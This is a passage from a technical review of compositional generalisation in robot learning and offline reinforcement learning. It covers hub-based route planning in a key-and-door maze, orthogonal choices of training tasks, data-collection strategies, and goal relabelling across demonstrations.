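A small example shows how this produces a new route. Suppose the expert has delivered blue then green from start 1, and blue then red from start 0, but blue then red is held out from start 1. Let B be the hub that the agent reaches by delivering the blue diamond, and let K₀, K₁, R and G be other hubs along the way. The two demonstrations become

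start 1 → K₁ → B → G → blue and green delivered,

start 0 → K₀ → B → R → blue and red delivered.

Both pass through B, so the arrows also permit

start 1 → K₁ → B → R → blue and red delivered.

This is stitching by searching a map, where temporal-difference learning would pass value back through B.

The join works only if the two visits to B fall into the same group, so the tolerance matters. Jacobson and Xue tried 17 values between 0.0001 and 1 and chose one based on the number of hubs and the distances between them.

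### How ZALT chooses and follows a route

Some routes along the arrows are impossible because the encoder may have merged moments in which the agent holds different keys. ZALT therefore trains another network with memory to estimate P(h′ | h₀, …, hₘ), the probability that hub h′ comes next given every hub visited so far. Hubs that have no arrow from the current one get a probability of zero.

Using the whole hub history brings back the problem that Hong and colleagues describe. In the example, the demonstration that went from start 1 through K₁ to B continued to G, so a model that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would give R zero probability at that point and rule out the held-out route. Jacobson and Xue first train the model on random walks along the arrows, which contain many combinations that the expert never showed, and then on the demonstrated sequences. The model is useful only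 if its predictions depend on which key the agent picked up but not on where the agent started. The training loss does not distinguish between the two, so the network has to learn the difference by generalising.

The search begins at the starting hub and repeatedly extends the cheapest partial route until one reaches a hub where the goal is complete. When it adds h′ to a route H, the cost becomes

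C(H′) = max(C(H), −log P(h′ | H)) + η,

where η is a small charge per hop. A small probability makes −log P large, so a route's least likely transition largely determines its cost. Take η = 0.01 and natural logarithms. A route of three hops with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 costs 1.62, while a route of four hops with probability 0.5 each costs 0.73, so the search prefers the longer route. Multiplying the probabilities would favour the shorter one, 0.16 against 0.06.

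This rule suits the maze because a transition with a probability of 0.5 may not be risky. Half the demonstrations may just have turned left at a fork and half turned right. A very low probability more likely means that the agent has the wrong key. However, the rule gives almost no weight to the number of slightly unreliable hops in a route, even though each one is another chance to fail. The search also discards transitions below a minimum probability and routes above a maximum length, and it reports failure if no route to the goal remains.

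ZALT follows the plan with a separate policy for each source hub, trained with behavioural cloning. Each policy receives the current observation, the recent history and the next hub on the plan, and returns an action. A hop takes about eight steps on average, so small errors have little time to build up before the next policy takes over. In a fifth of the training cases, Jacobson and Xue shifted the boundaries of the demonstrated segment by up to three steps, so that a policy would still work if it started slightly early or late.

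This design also makes use of the failed demonstrations. An expert who delivers the wrong diamond still shows how to get from the key room to a door, and a hop policy can copy that part of the run regardless of what happens later.

### Results

Jacobson and Xue compared ZALT with four methods that also received the goal and had a memory of recent steps. DQN+BC combines temporal-difference learning with behavioural cloning. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values from the recorded actions and gives more weight to copying the better ones. Option-Critic learns a set of longer behaviours and when to stop each one. The table shows counts converted from the published percentages.

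| Method | Held-out pairs completed, of 18 | Seen pairs completed, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ZALT | 10 | 13 |
| DQN+BC | 1 | 2 |
| CQL | 0 | At most 2 |
| IQL | 0 | At most 2 |
| Option-Critic | 0 | At most 2 |
| ZALT with breadth-first search instead of the hub-history model | 0 | 0 |
| ZALT without memory in the encoder | 0 | 0 |

ZALT averaged 33.6 arrow crossings and 244 steps on seen pairs, and 33.4 crossings and 281 steps on held-out pairs. Planning over hubs therefore reduced some 250 decisions to about 33. The higher step count on held-out pairs may only reflect the larger number of failures, rather than more roundabout routes. All four averages are consistent with whole-number totals over 18 runs, which suggests that they include the failed runs. If every failed run lasted the full 400 steps, the successful runs averaged about 184 steps on seen pairs and 187 on held-out pairs.

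The four other methods then trained in the maze for 500 episodes, with 25 updates per episode. Afterwards none could complete a held-out pair, including DQN+BC, which had one success before this training. A task requires twelve correct pick-ups and uses in a workable order, and the reward for success comes only at the end, so an agent that starts out failing probably receives it very rarely.

The last two rows of the table show tests of ZALT's own parts. Breadth-first search, which finds the route with the fewest hops regardless of their probability, led the agent into impossible routes. The hubs therefore left out something that mattered, because if each one had fixed which object the agent was carrying and which doors were open, every route along the arrows should have been possible. The hub-history model evidently made up for some of the distinctions the encoder had lost. Jacobson and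 Xue's example of an impossible route is opening the blue lock with the red key. However, their appendix lists the red key as one of the two that open the blue diamond's door, so either the example or the list seems to be wrong.

These two failures show that ZALT needs both parts in this maze, but not that it needs them specifically for new combinations, because the seen pairs failed too. Graph search without a hub-history model also works well where nothing important is hidden. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) gave trained policies intermediate goals along the shortest path through 4,000 recorded states, without changing the policies. In a giant maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the success rate of one policy trained only on short pieces of route rose from 1.4% to 78.6%. That maze has no keys, so the robot's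 current state determines where it can go next.

### Why the baselines' failure says little about composition

A policy that cannot reproduce demonstrated routes has not learned the parts it would need to recombine. DQN+BC completed only 2 of the 18 seen pairs, so we can learn almost nothing from its single held-out success about its ability to combine what it had learned. Ghugare and colleagues measure generalisation by subtracting the seen score from the held-out score, which here gives −17 percentage points for ZALT and −6 for DQN+BC. DQN+BC generalises better on that measure only because its seen score was too low to drop much further.

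The failed demonstrations outnumber the successful ones by almost seven to one, which may explain part of the problem. If the cloning part of DQN+BC copied the failed ones too, it mostly learned to make mistakes. The baselines also had to learn from a reward at the end of a long task, with only one successful example of each seen pair.

It is also unclear which reward the methods compared with ZALT received. In their main text, Jacobson and Xue give a reward of 1 for success and subtract a small amount, such as 0.001, for every other step. In the appendix, success earns 100, each step loses 0.1, and wrong deposits carry a further penalty. The appendix figures are 100 times those in the main text, so apart from the deposit penalty, the two versions favour the same behaviour. But the scale can still affect training. In DQN+BC, for example, larger rewards give the value error more weight relative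 to the cloning error. The discrepancy does not affect ZALT, which does not use rewards.

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes a more informative baseline, which succeeds when the demonstrations cover whole routes and fails when they contain only pieces. This baseline, HIQL, learns to propose its own subgoals. In the giant maze, it scored 67.3 out of 100 when the data contained long routes, but 1.0 when the data contained only short ones. HIQL could evidently control the robot and find its way around the maze, so it failed on the second dataset because it could not join the short routes. The paper's graph-based method scored 77.6 with the long routes and 88.3 with the short ones. The test by Opryshko and colleagues isolates planning even better, because the policy is identical with and without the graph.

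*Missing Bridges* (Jacobson, Qureshi and Xue, 2026), the successor to ZALT, tested the same kind of hubs against a stronger baseline. In its tasks, a simulated robot arm takes three canisters from a shelf in a given order. Six shelf layouts and 12 orders make 72 tasks, and the expert demonstrated 24 of them. From these demonstrations alone, the hub-based agent completed 42 tasks, while an ordinary goal-conditioned policy without hubs completed 33. At least nine of those 33 must have been held out, since only 24 tasks were demonstrated. The hubs still helped, but much less than in the maze. The shelf tasks are also much easier to learn, because a demonstration averages about eight actions, a camera above the shelf shows every canister, and the simulator removes invalid actions before the policy chooses.

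The size of ZALT's lead is also uncertain because its score records one outcome per start–goal pair, and Jacobson and Xue report no variation between training runs. Opryshko and colleagues trained eight copies of each policy and tested each copy 50 times per task. Their 78.6% result still had a standard deviation of 13.4 points between copies, equivalent to more than two tasks out of 18. Variation of that size would probably not explain a lead of ten tasks to one, but it might explain the three-task gap between ZALT's seen and held-out scores.

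### How much of a held-out task is new

Every held-out goal has a successful demonstration from at least one other start, and the walls, doors, keys and diamonds never move. The three starts are also close together, at grid positions (3, 3), (3, 6) and (6, 3), and the agent faces the same way in each. Unless a wall is in the way, (3, 3) is three steps from either of the others.

ZALT could therefore complete a held-out pair by walking from its own start to the nearest point on another start's route and following that route to the end. Since every task begins with a trip to the key room, the routes may well meet there. The rest of the 200-step run, including both deliveries, could then copy one demonstration exactly, with a single join near the beginning as the only new part.

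Some held-out pairs also allow a later join, at the barrel. In the earlier example, the expert had delivered blue first from start 1, so the agent could copy that delivery and then switch to the route for red. A barrel join requires the expert to have delivered the goal's first diamond from the same start. Only three goals begin with each colour, so the six seen goals from any start must begin with at least two colours, and a barrel join is possible for any held-out goal that begins with one of them. This join would be more demanding, because the agent would have to link two halves of about 100 steps each. Jacobson and Xue do not report which joins ZALT used, or which held-out pairs it completed.

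A simple replay test would show how much the fixed layout helps. The agent moves by whole cells and turns by right angles, so if each action always has the same effect, an agent could complete all 18 seen pairs by repeating the recorded actions without looking at the images. It could also complete any held-out pair, with plenty of steps to spare, by first walking to a start with a recorded route to the goal. ZALT had a harder task, because it had to recognise places from images and was not given the short walk between starts. But the maze does not test whether ZALT would cope with a door or a key in a new position, where copying a recorded route would fail.

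### When a needed transition is missing

Jacobson and Xue name four limitations of ZALT. It needs demonstrations that share reusable stretches of behaviour. Its hubs are only as good as the encoder's lists. The number of hub histories to search can grow quickly as the map gets larger and forks more. The map is fixed after training, so ZALT cannot add a hub or an arrow when the agent discovers something new.

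They regard ZALT's restriction to demonstrated transitions as an advantage, because the agent does not attempt a stretch it has no examples of. That is reasonable in a maze where one wrong key ends the run. The drawback is that a two-step gap between otherwise complete routes makes a task as impossible as a 100-step gap does.

Baek and colleagues take more risk by linking any two groups of states with a short enough estimated travel time between them, even if no recorded run went directly from one to the other. This worked very well in the giant maze, but if the estimate ignored a locked door, the agent would try to go through it.

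Opryshko and colleagues keep every link but penalise the doubtful ones. When the estimated distance x between two states is at least a threshold τ, the link's weight is x × 1000^(x/τ) instead of x, so a link exactly at the threshold has a weight 1,000 times its length. The search uses such a link only if there is no safer route. Removing the long links, which is closer to ZALT's approach, often broke the graph into disconnected parts and caused failures on the stitching tasks. The penalty cannot replace missing data, and the method gained at most two percentage points on four robot-manipulation tasks with few recorded states between start and goal.

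In *Missing Bridges*, the agent instead asks the expert for new demonstrations. For each pair of unconnected hubs, it calculates how much a new arrow would raise the expected success rate over all tasks, then requests a demonstration of the best one. The shelf data makes this a severe test because the three groups of layouts have no orders in common, so no chain of seen pairs in the task table links one group to another. The agent nevertheless completed at least 18 of the 48 held-out tasks before it made any request, so the demonstrations must have shared shelf states that the table does not show. Three requested demonstrations, totalling five moves, then raised the number of completed tasks from 42 to 54, 64 and finally 72.

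The choice of demonstration mattered a great deal. An agent that picked its requests at random from the same list of missing arrows completed 88.6% of the tasks after 20 demonstrations. On average, it had no route for 3.8 tasks and failed to follow the route it had for 4.4. These failures need different remedies, because demonstrating a missing transition does little for a policy that cannot carry out the transitions it already has. Jacobson and Xue do not divide ZALT's eight held-out maze failures this way, so those failures could come from gaps in the map, impossible plans or mistakes within a hop. The five failures on seen pairs cannot come from gaps in the demonstrations, because the expert had shown each of those routes in full.

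## Experiments that change which combinations are demonstrated

The maze test used only one set of demonstrations, so we cannot tell how much ZALT's score depended on which 18 pairs the expert solved. Wang and colleagues varied the demonstrated combinations in simulated robot tasks while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. A policy trained on only 4 of the 64 combinations, which together included every part, failed on almost all the others. A policy trained on 16 well-chosen combinations did about as well on the other 48 as a policy trained on all 64 did overall.

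### The same demonstrations spread over more tasks

The task families are the three from the opening section: one object and one container (16 combinations), one object, one container and a button (64), and two objects and two containers (144). A motion-planning program generated 500, 300 and 100 demonstrations per task respectively. The policy receives two camera views, the gripper's state and the instruction. It learns by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into actions like those in the demonstrations. The images first pass through DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that Wang and colleagues left unchanged.

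The smallest training set limits the fixed total number of demonstrations. In the button family, four tasks with 300 demonstrations each provide at most 1,200, which is 75 per task when spread over 16 tasks and about 19 per task over all 64. Wang and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds and normally tested each trained copy 30 times per task.

Every training set had single-part coverage. The table shows results for the button family.

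| Training tasks, of 64 | Success on held-out tasks | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83% | 0.00648 | 0.03421 |
| 8 | 23.93% | 0.00663 | 0.01548 |
| 16 | 82.29% | 0.00667 | 0.00756 |

The loss measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions. On seen tasks, it barely changes and is lowest for the policy that generalises worst, so checking only those tasks would not have revealed the failure. On held-out tasks, the loss falls from about five times the seen-task loss to 1.13 times.

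The four-task policy did worse than chance on the held-out tasks. A robot that chose its object, container and button at random, and made no mistakes in carrying out those choices, would complete 1.6% of them. The policy probably repeated the pairings from its demonstrations, such as taking object 1 to container 1 whatever the instruction, which always fails on a new pairing.

In the family without a button, success levelled off once the demonstrations covered about 8 of the 16 tasks. Each task there is a single object–container pair, so the policy had never seen the pair in any held-out task. Pairwise coverage is therefore not always necessary. By the chain rule from the additive table, linking four objects and four containers takes at least seven tasks. This is close to the point where success levelled off, but that may be a coincidence.

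### Counting seen pairs

Each button task combines three parts, which form three pairs. Wang and colleagues define a held-out task's seen-pair count as the number of these pairs that occur in at least one training task. A count of 3 means that the policy was trained on every pair, but never on all three parts together.

Larger training sets usually contain more pairs. The average seen-pair count for a held-out task is 0.6 with four training tasks and about 1.8 with 16 tasks chosen at random. The rise in success from four to 16 tasks could therefore come from the number of tasks or from the pairs they contain.

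Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seen-pair count from that of training-set size by comparing held-out tasks across training sets of the same size, using 55 sets in all. Success generally rose with the seen-pair count, most clearly for training sets of up to 12 tasks. With two example training sets of 10 tasks, the policy mostly succeeded on held-out tasks with high counts and failed on those with low counts.

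This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pairs. In an uneven set of 10 tasks, one object may appear four times and another only once. Held-out tasks with the common object tend to have higher counts, but the policy has also practised more with that object. Showing every part equally often avoids this problem.

### Building an orthogonal design

An orthogonal design is a set of tasks in which every pair of parts appears equally often. A small one might use three objects, three containers and three stations to which the robot must carry the filled container, with each set numbered from 0 to 2. For each pairing of object and container, the station's number is the sum of their numbers, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more.

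| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | Station 0 | Station 1 | Station 2 |
| Object 1 | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 0 |
| Object 2 | Station 2 | Station 0 | Station 1 |

Each cell is one training task, so every object–container pair appears once. Each station appears once in every row and once in every column, so every object–station pair and every container–station pair also appears once. The nine cells are the training set, and the other 18 of the 27 combinations are held out for the test. One held-out task is object 0, container 0, station 1. Its object–container pair occurs in the first row's first cell, its object–station pair in the first row's second cell, and its container–station pair in the second row's first cell, so its seen-pair count is 3.

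The same recipe with four options gives a 16-task set like the one that produced the 78.2% success rate mentioned earlier. A second policy, trained on all 64 tasks, succeeded on 78.6% of trials overall. It had demonstrations of every task it was tested on, but only a quarter as many per task, because the total number of demonstrations was fixed. Wang and colleagues also varied the total. The orthogonal set gave better results than the full set when demonstrations were scarce, and the difference shrank as the total grew.

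Choosing tasks carefully seems to matter most when there are few tasks or few demonstrations. Seen pairs made the most difference in smaller sets. These results do not show that the 16 tasks must be orthogonal, and the 82.29% in the earlier table also comes from 16 training tasks.

As the number of choices grows, a smaller share of the combinations is needed to include every pair. Sixteen tasks can do this for up to five choices with four options each, and five such choices allow 1,024 combinations. This does not show that a policy trained on those 16 would complete the other 1,008. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may need training sets that also include particular triples or larger groups of parts.

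Another experiment used the nine-task design with human demonstrations, 30 per task, in a different simulator. The policy succeeded on 11.67% of trials on the nine seen tasks and 12.96% on the 18 held-out ones. Random choice would give 3.7%, so the policy was probably using the instruction. But it failed about seven times out of eight on the seen tasks, which left little room to do worse on the held-out ones, so the similar scores are weak evidence of generalisation.

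### Missing skills or wrong choices

A policy trained on four tasks might fail because it lacks a skill, such as placing object 1 in container 2, or because it has the skills but selects the wrong ones when an instruction is new. To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained a policy for 100,000 steps on the four diagonal tasks, then for another 5,000 steps on just one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks.

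With a few extra demonstrations, success on the 60 tasks outside the diagonal rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. Training from scratch with the same total budget gave much weaker results, so the robot must have learned much of how to grasp, place and press from the diagonal tasks. Before the extra demonstrations, it lacked the link between a new instruction and the right skills.

The policy had seen a demonstration of every task by the time it reached 54.7%, so that figure is not a zero-shot result. Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only the 16 orthogonal tasks for the extra training, which leaves at least 44 tasks with no demonstration. With 16 or 32 extra demonstrations, the orthogonal tasks gave higher held-out success than randomly chosen ones.

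The improvement could also have come from new camera views, because the extra demonstrations show the robot holding object 1 above container 2, which never happens in the diagonal data. A different experiment makes this less likely to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy that works in stages and receives only the active part of the instruction, with a tracker that identifies the current stage from the simulator's object positions. This policy was trained on few tasks and saw no extra arrangements of objects and containers, but it still did well on held-out button tasks, so unfamiliar views alone evidently do not prevent success.

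The extra training lowered success on the original four tasks, and a policy first trained on the 16 orthogonal tasks also got worse on held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the 64 new demonstrations. Adding one demonstration per task helps a policy with poor coverage but can harm one that already generalises.

### When an early choice depends on a later instruction

The two-object family differs from the button family because the first placement depends on a later part of the instruction. If the second object belongs in container 3, the robot must avoid container 3 when it places the first object.

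The important pair is therefore the first object and the second container. Wang and colleagues used a version with 36 tasks and 12 such pairs. Each training set had 12 tasks, but one set covered all 12 pairs and the others covered only 9, 6 or 4. When training covered fewer pairs, success on held-out tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object into the forbidden container. Wang and colleagues call this a same-container violation and calculate its rate only over trials where the robot completed the first placement.

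Success on the seen tasks, by contrast, rose as the number of pairs fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having more demonstrations of each remaining pair. Choosing a training set by success on the seen tasks would therefore have selected the one that generalised worst.

With only four pairs, the robot also became much worse at grasping. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a false link between the first and second objects, but their design points to a link between the first object and the forbidden container. Four pairs can fill 12 tasks only if each pair appears with all three possible second objects. If all four first objects appear in training, each one then always goes with the same forbidden container, while the second object varies freely. The policy could therefore have learned to use the container's name to decide which object to grasp first, and would hesitate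 or choose wrongly when a task paired that container with a different first object.

A larger version with 48 tasks and 16 pairs gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues again kept the number of training tasks fixed while reducing the pairs to 12, 9 and 6.

They also tested the policy that receives only the active part of the instruction. It had worked well in the button family, but here it does not receive the name of the forbidden container during the first placement. If the demonstrations cover all the tasks equally, the first object goes into each of the four containers equally often, so even if this policy copied the demonstrations perfectly, it would choose the forbidden container in a quarter of the trials. The policy with the full instruction had a much lower violation rate when trained on 16 tasks that included every pair, and it kept this advantage when both policies were trained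 on all 48 tasks.

Besides the missing pairs, this family is hard because the instruction does not specify the first container. The demonstrations therefore show several correct actions for the same situation, which are harder to copy. When Wang and colleagues removed the container from the instruction in the simplest family, the success rate fell from 71.05% to 49.95%.

All these policies were trained from scratch, except for a pretrained vision network. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tests pretrained robot models with the same diagonal pattern. The demonstrations cover the four cube–plate pairs of matching colour and leave out the other 12.

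### When changing the scene is the main cost

Every combination takes the same effort to demonstrate in Wang and colleagues' simulator, but on a real robot someone has to change the table, move the camera or fetch another object. Gao, Xie and colleagues therefore measured the effort of collecting a dataset by the number of changes to the scene in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024). They call each thing that can vary a "factor", and compared seven ways of collecting demonstrations.

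| Strategy | What changes during collection |
|---|---|
| No Variation | Nothing |
| Single Factor | One factor, with all others fixed |
| Diagonal | Every factor at once, always to values not yet used |
| L | One factor at a time, starting from the same basic scene |
| Stair | One factor at a time, keeping earlier changes |
| Random | Every factor at once, to a random combination |
| Complete | Factors change until every combination has appeared |

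The first simulation experiment varied two factors with ten values each. The Diagonal, L and Stair strategies often performed nearly as well as Complete after 20 changes, while Complete needed at least 100. With five factors there were 100,000 combinations, and only Stair did substantially better than Random. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 also helped only Stair. Extra demonstrations did little when none of the factors varied.

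Diagonal performed well, whereas Wang and colleagues' diagonal policy failed. The results probably differ because most of the simulated factors, such as the table's texture and the camera's position, do not change what the robot should do. A policy that learns to ignore them can handle any combination. In the button family, every part of the instruction changes the correct action, so the policy has to learn which part controls which stage, and the diagonal tasks don't show this.

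Gao and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm fit this explanation. The arm had to put a fork into a container, and the setup varied in five factors with four values each, giving 1,024 combinations. Under the L strategy, people demonstrated 16 of these combinations ten times each. The researchers then tested the policy on new combinations in which two factors had changed. It succeeded on 8 of 9 combinations of a new fork with a new table texture. When the fork position and table height changed, which both affect the grasp, it succeeded on only 2 of 9.

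Overall, the policy succeeded on 59 of 90 new combinations when it was also trained on BridgeData V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and on 28 without that data. With BridgeData V2 but no variation in the new demonstrations, it succeeded on 22. In two kitchens absent from the new demonstrations, Stair scored 31 of 40 with BridgeData V2, L scored 24 and No Variation scored 1. Without BridgeData V2, L scored 11 and Stair scored 0, so Stair's advantage over L is less certain than the benefit of varying the scene at all.

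An orthogonal design could have included every pair of factor values in the same 16 scenes. But each new scene would have changed four of the five factors, for a total of 65 factor settings including the first scene, compared with 20 for Stair. Covering every pair is therefore more practical when a program generates the demonstrations than when a person has to rearrange a kitchen.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, start with diagonal combinations and add others over several rounds of training. They report a gain of more than 45% with five to ten times fewer demonstrations than data collection without this strategy. Their method changes both the choice of combinations and the training schedule, so the gain may not come from the combinations alone.

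### More data or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more data alone would help image-recognition networks generalise to unseen combinations. They trained the networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other attribute. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones, even with up to four times as many images.

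More images could not have helped in that case, because each colour always came with the same shape. The results for k = 2 are more informative, because each colour then appears with two shapes. Accuracy at naming handwritten digits in unseen colours still fell by about 78%.

Performance improved when Uselis and colleagues added more values or more combinations. With fewer than 10% of combinations in training, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. With 25–75%, they reached 60–80% accuracy, and above 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best version of each network.

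Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded about 80% of the time when trained on demonstrations of only 25% of combinations. Its task was easier in one respect because the instruction listed the object, container and button separately. The policy also used a pretrained vision network, and Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained networks generalised better to unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch, though still imperfectly.

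Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can be enough if the network represents each picture as the sum of one vector for each attribute. This is the additive table with vectors in place of numbers. The chain rule still applies, so the combinations must also link all the values. Their networks came close to such sums only after training on most of the combinations, so a network may need to see many combinations to learn the structure that would make a few sufficient.

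Redhardt and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues both found that new combinations help, although their conclusions about scale seem to conflict. Redhardt and colleagues, who concluded that scale can produce compositional generalisation, increased the number of different training tasks and the size of the network. Uselis and colleagues' unsuccessful test added more images of the same combinations.

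Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested the effects of more combinations and more images separately in networks that draw coloured shapes. With a fixed number of training images, showing more combinations improved the drawings of unseen ones, even though there were fewer images per combination. Showing more images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared in two combinations on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

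The rule failed for shape and number of objects. Even with 75% of combinations in training, the network drew the right shape in only 10.0% of unseen cases and the right number in 46.4%. In most of the drawings, objects touched and merged. Drawing several objects of a given shape requires leaving room between them, so the two attributes interact in a way that colour and shape do not. The poor results for fork position and table height may have a similar cause.

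Variety in the training data also helps in language tasks. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) found that networks handled unseen sentence structures better when the data contained more ways of building the relevant kind of phrase. Robot studies have found that variety helps in entirely new scenes too. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study by Lin and colleagues (2025) with over 40,000 demonstrations, in which performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. One object in each of 32 environments was enough for about 90% success in new environments with new objects.

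The kind of variety matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), eight training tasks with different scenes helped more with new scenes, while eight with different objects helped more with new objects. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) concludes that some kinds of variety matter less than others and may even be harmful.

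### New combinations that are not really new

A test can overstate generalisation if a held-out combination has the same effect as a seen one. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences sometimes give the same result. Networks that learned only from final answers scored about 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, but close to 0% when none did.

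Wang and colleagues' button tasks avoid this problem because each instruction requires a different object, container or button. The maze would have the problem if a test used key orders left out of the demonstrations, because a door's two keys work in either order. An agent told to use them in an unseen order could ignore the instruction, repeat the demonstrated order and still reach the diamond.

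Networks that also learned from the intermediate results did much better, scoring near-perfectly on unseen sequences of the same length as in training. Robot demonstrations resemble this kind of training, since they show every step of a task. But even these networks did worse when operations appeared in different positions in training and test. On one of the two datasets, changing which operations followed each other did little harm unless some pairs were almost or entirely absent from training. In a task like the maze, generalisation may therefore depend on whether the expert has delivered each colour both first and second, as well as on which colours it has delivered together.

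## Comparisons of learning methods on the same partial data

Wang and colleagues mostly varied which combinations the expert demonstrated rather than the learning method. Other studies compare learning methods on the same demonstrations. They find that plain behavioural cloning usually does poorly when no single recording connects the start to the goal, but improves a lot when it also trains on goals from other recordings. Temporal-difference learning often helps too, but isn't always necessary, and it can fail when a new route takes the agent into unfamiliar states.

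### Test pairs that were already in the training data

Researchers long used the mazes in D4RL, a collection of recorded runs, to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most pairs of start and goal used in the test already occurred in the data. The recorded runs begin in one region of the maze and end in one of several goal regions, and the test takes its starts and goals from similar regions. An agent can therefore score well by copying complete routes.

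The recorded agent also tended to move in the same direction at a given place, whatever its goal. For example, it always went right along the top row of the smallest maze, so a policy could learn to go right there without using the goal.

These flaws may explain why behavioural cloning had done so well on the D4RL mazes, although nothing in its training joins recordings. They also make it harder to interpret the benchmark results behind the conventional view, restated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that value-based methods are better at stitching. Ghugare and colleagues point out that researchers use "stitching" to mean picking out a short route that is rare in the data, improving repeatedly on the behaviour that produced the data, or connecting states that never occur in the same recording. Only the last of these requires a new combination, and a method can beat cloning on D4RL without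 that ability.

Ghugare and colleagues therefore recorded new data in the same mazes, using a ball in some and a simulated four-legged robot in others. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Starts and goals within a region were random, so the agent travelled each corridor in both directions. Each test paired a start in one region with a goal in another.

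Two forms of behavioural cloning struggled on this data: the Decision Transformer, which uses the recent history, and RvS, which uses only the current state and the goal. Increasing the data from 1 million to 10 million steps hardly helped the Decision Transformer, and adding layers to its network made no difference. As in the five-state example, more data from the same policies added no new connections.

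### Relabelling goals across demonstrations

Ghugare and colleagues let behavioural cloning train on goals from other recordings by adding about five lines of code. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Before training, sort all recorded states into k groups of nearby states. They used 20, 40 or 80 groups, depending on the size of the maze.
2. Draw a training example as usual: a state s, the recorded action a, and a goal g from later in the same recording.
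3. With probability 0.5, replace the goal. To do this, find the group that contains g, pick a random state w from that group, and pick a random state g̃ that comes after w in w's own recording. Use g̃ as the new goal.
4. Add −log π(a | s, goal) to the loss, using g̃ if step 3 replaced the goal and g if it did not.
5. After each batch of examples, adjust the policy to reduce the average loss, and repeat from step 2 until training ends.

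In the opening example, two runs pass through the hallway. The first step from the west door might have the hallway as its goal g. The state w can then come from the other run, and the new goal g̃ can be the red diamond. This gives the policy a training example of what to do at the west door when the goal is the red diamond, although no recorded run goes from the west door to the red diamond.

Relabelling improved both cloning methods on five of the six maze tasks and helped in most of the tests with camera images. The largest gain in any environment was a factor of 2.5. Grouping the states by position alone, ignoring details such as speed, could do better still. The number of groups did not matter much, since every value that Ghugare and colleagues tried in two of the mazes beat plain cloning.

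The method needs two recordings that pass close to each other and a distance measure that reflects how easily the agent can get from one state to the other. Two states on opposite sides of a thin wall may be close in a straight line but many steps apart. Ghugare and colleagues prove that relabelling approximates one switch between recordings, assuming that nearby states are about equally easy to reach and that no group contains more than two states. The groups are far larger in practice (1 million states in 40 groups is an average of 25,000 per group), so the proof explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will.

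Each relabelled goal also involves only one switch, from the original recording to the one that contains w. A route that combines pieces of four recordings needs three switches, so relabelling produces no training example that connects its start directly to its end.

### Shared waypoints and familiar states

Because two recordings rarely share an exact state outside small grids, Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stitching.

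In exact stitching, one training run goes from s to a waypoint w and another goes from the same w to g, but none goes from s to g. In generalised stitching, one run goes from s to w′ and another from w″ to g, and the two share no waypoint. The agent succeeds only if its network treats w′ and w″ as similar enough.

They also distinguish closed tests, which the agent can solve without leaving the states in the training data, from open tests, where an efficient solution is likely to take it into new states. An agent may fail an open test because it cannot combine what it has learned or because it does not know how to act in a state it has never seen, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

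### Moving boxes across a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a grid without walls, where the agent cannot get stuck as it picks up boxes and carries them to target cells. They compared DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, with two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and C-learning. Both Monte Carlo methods learn to distinguish states that came later in the same run from states drawn at random.

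The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four equal quarters. In training, the agent must move all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It could do this by combining two familiar moves, first to an adjacent quarter and then to the target.

With one box, DQN was nearly perfect in both training and test, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN still had meaningful success, but its test score also fell, reaching 0% with four boxes.

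Counting the possible arrangements makes this decline easier to understand. An efficient training run keeps all the boxes within two adjacent quarters. One box can still appear anywhere on the grid, so the one-box test is effectively closed. With more boxes, the share of all arrangements that fit within two adjacent quarters drops quickly:

| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Within two adjacent quarters |
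|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

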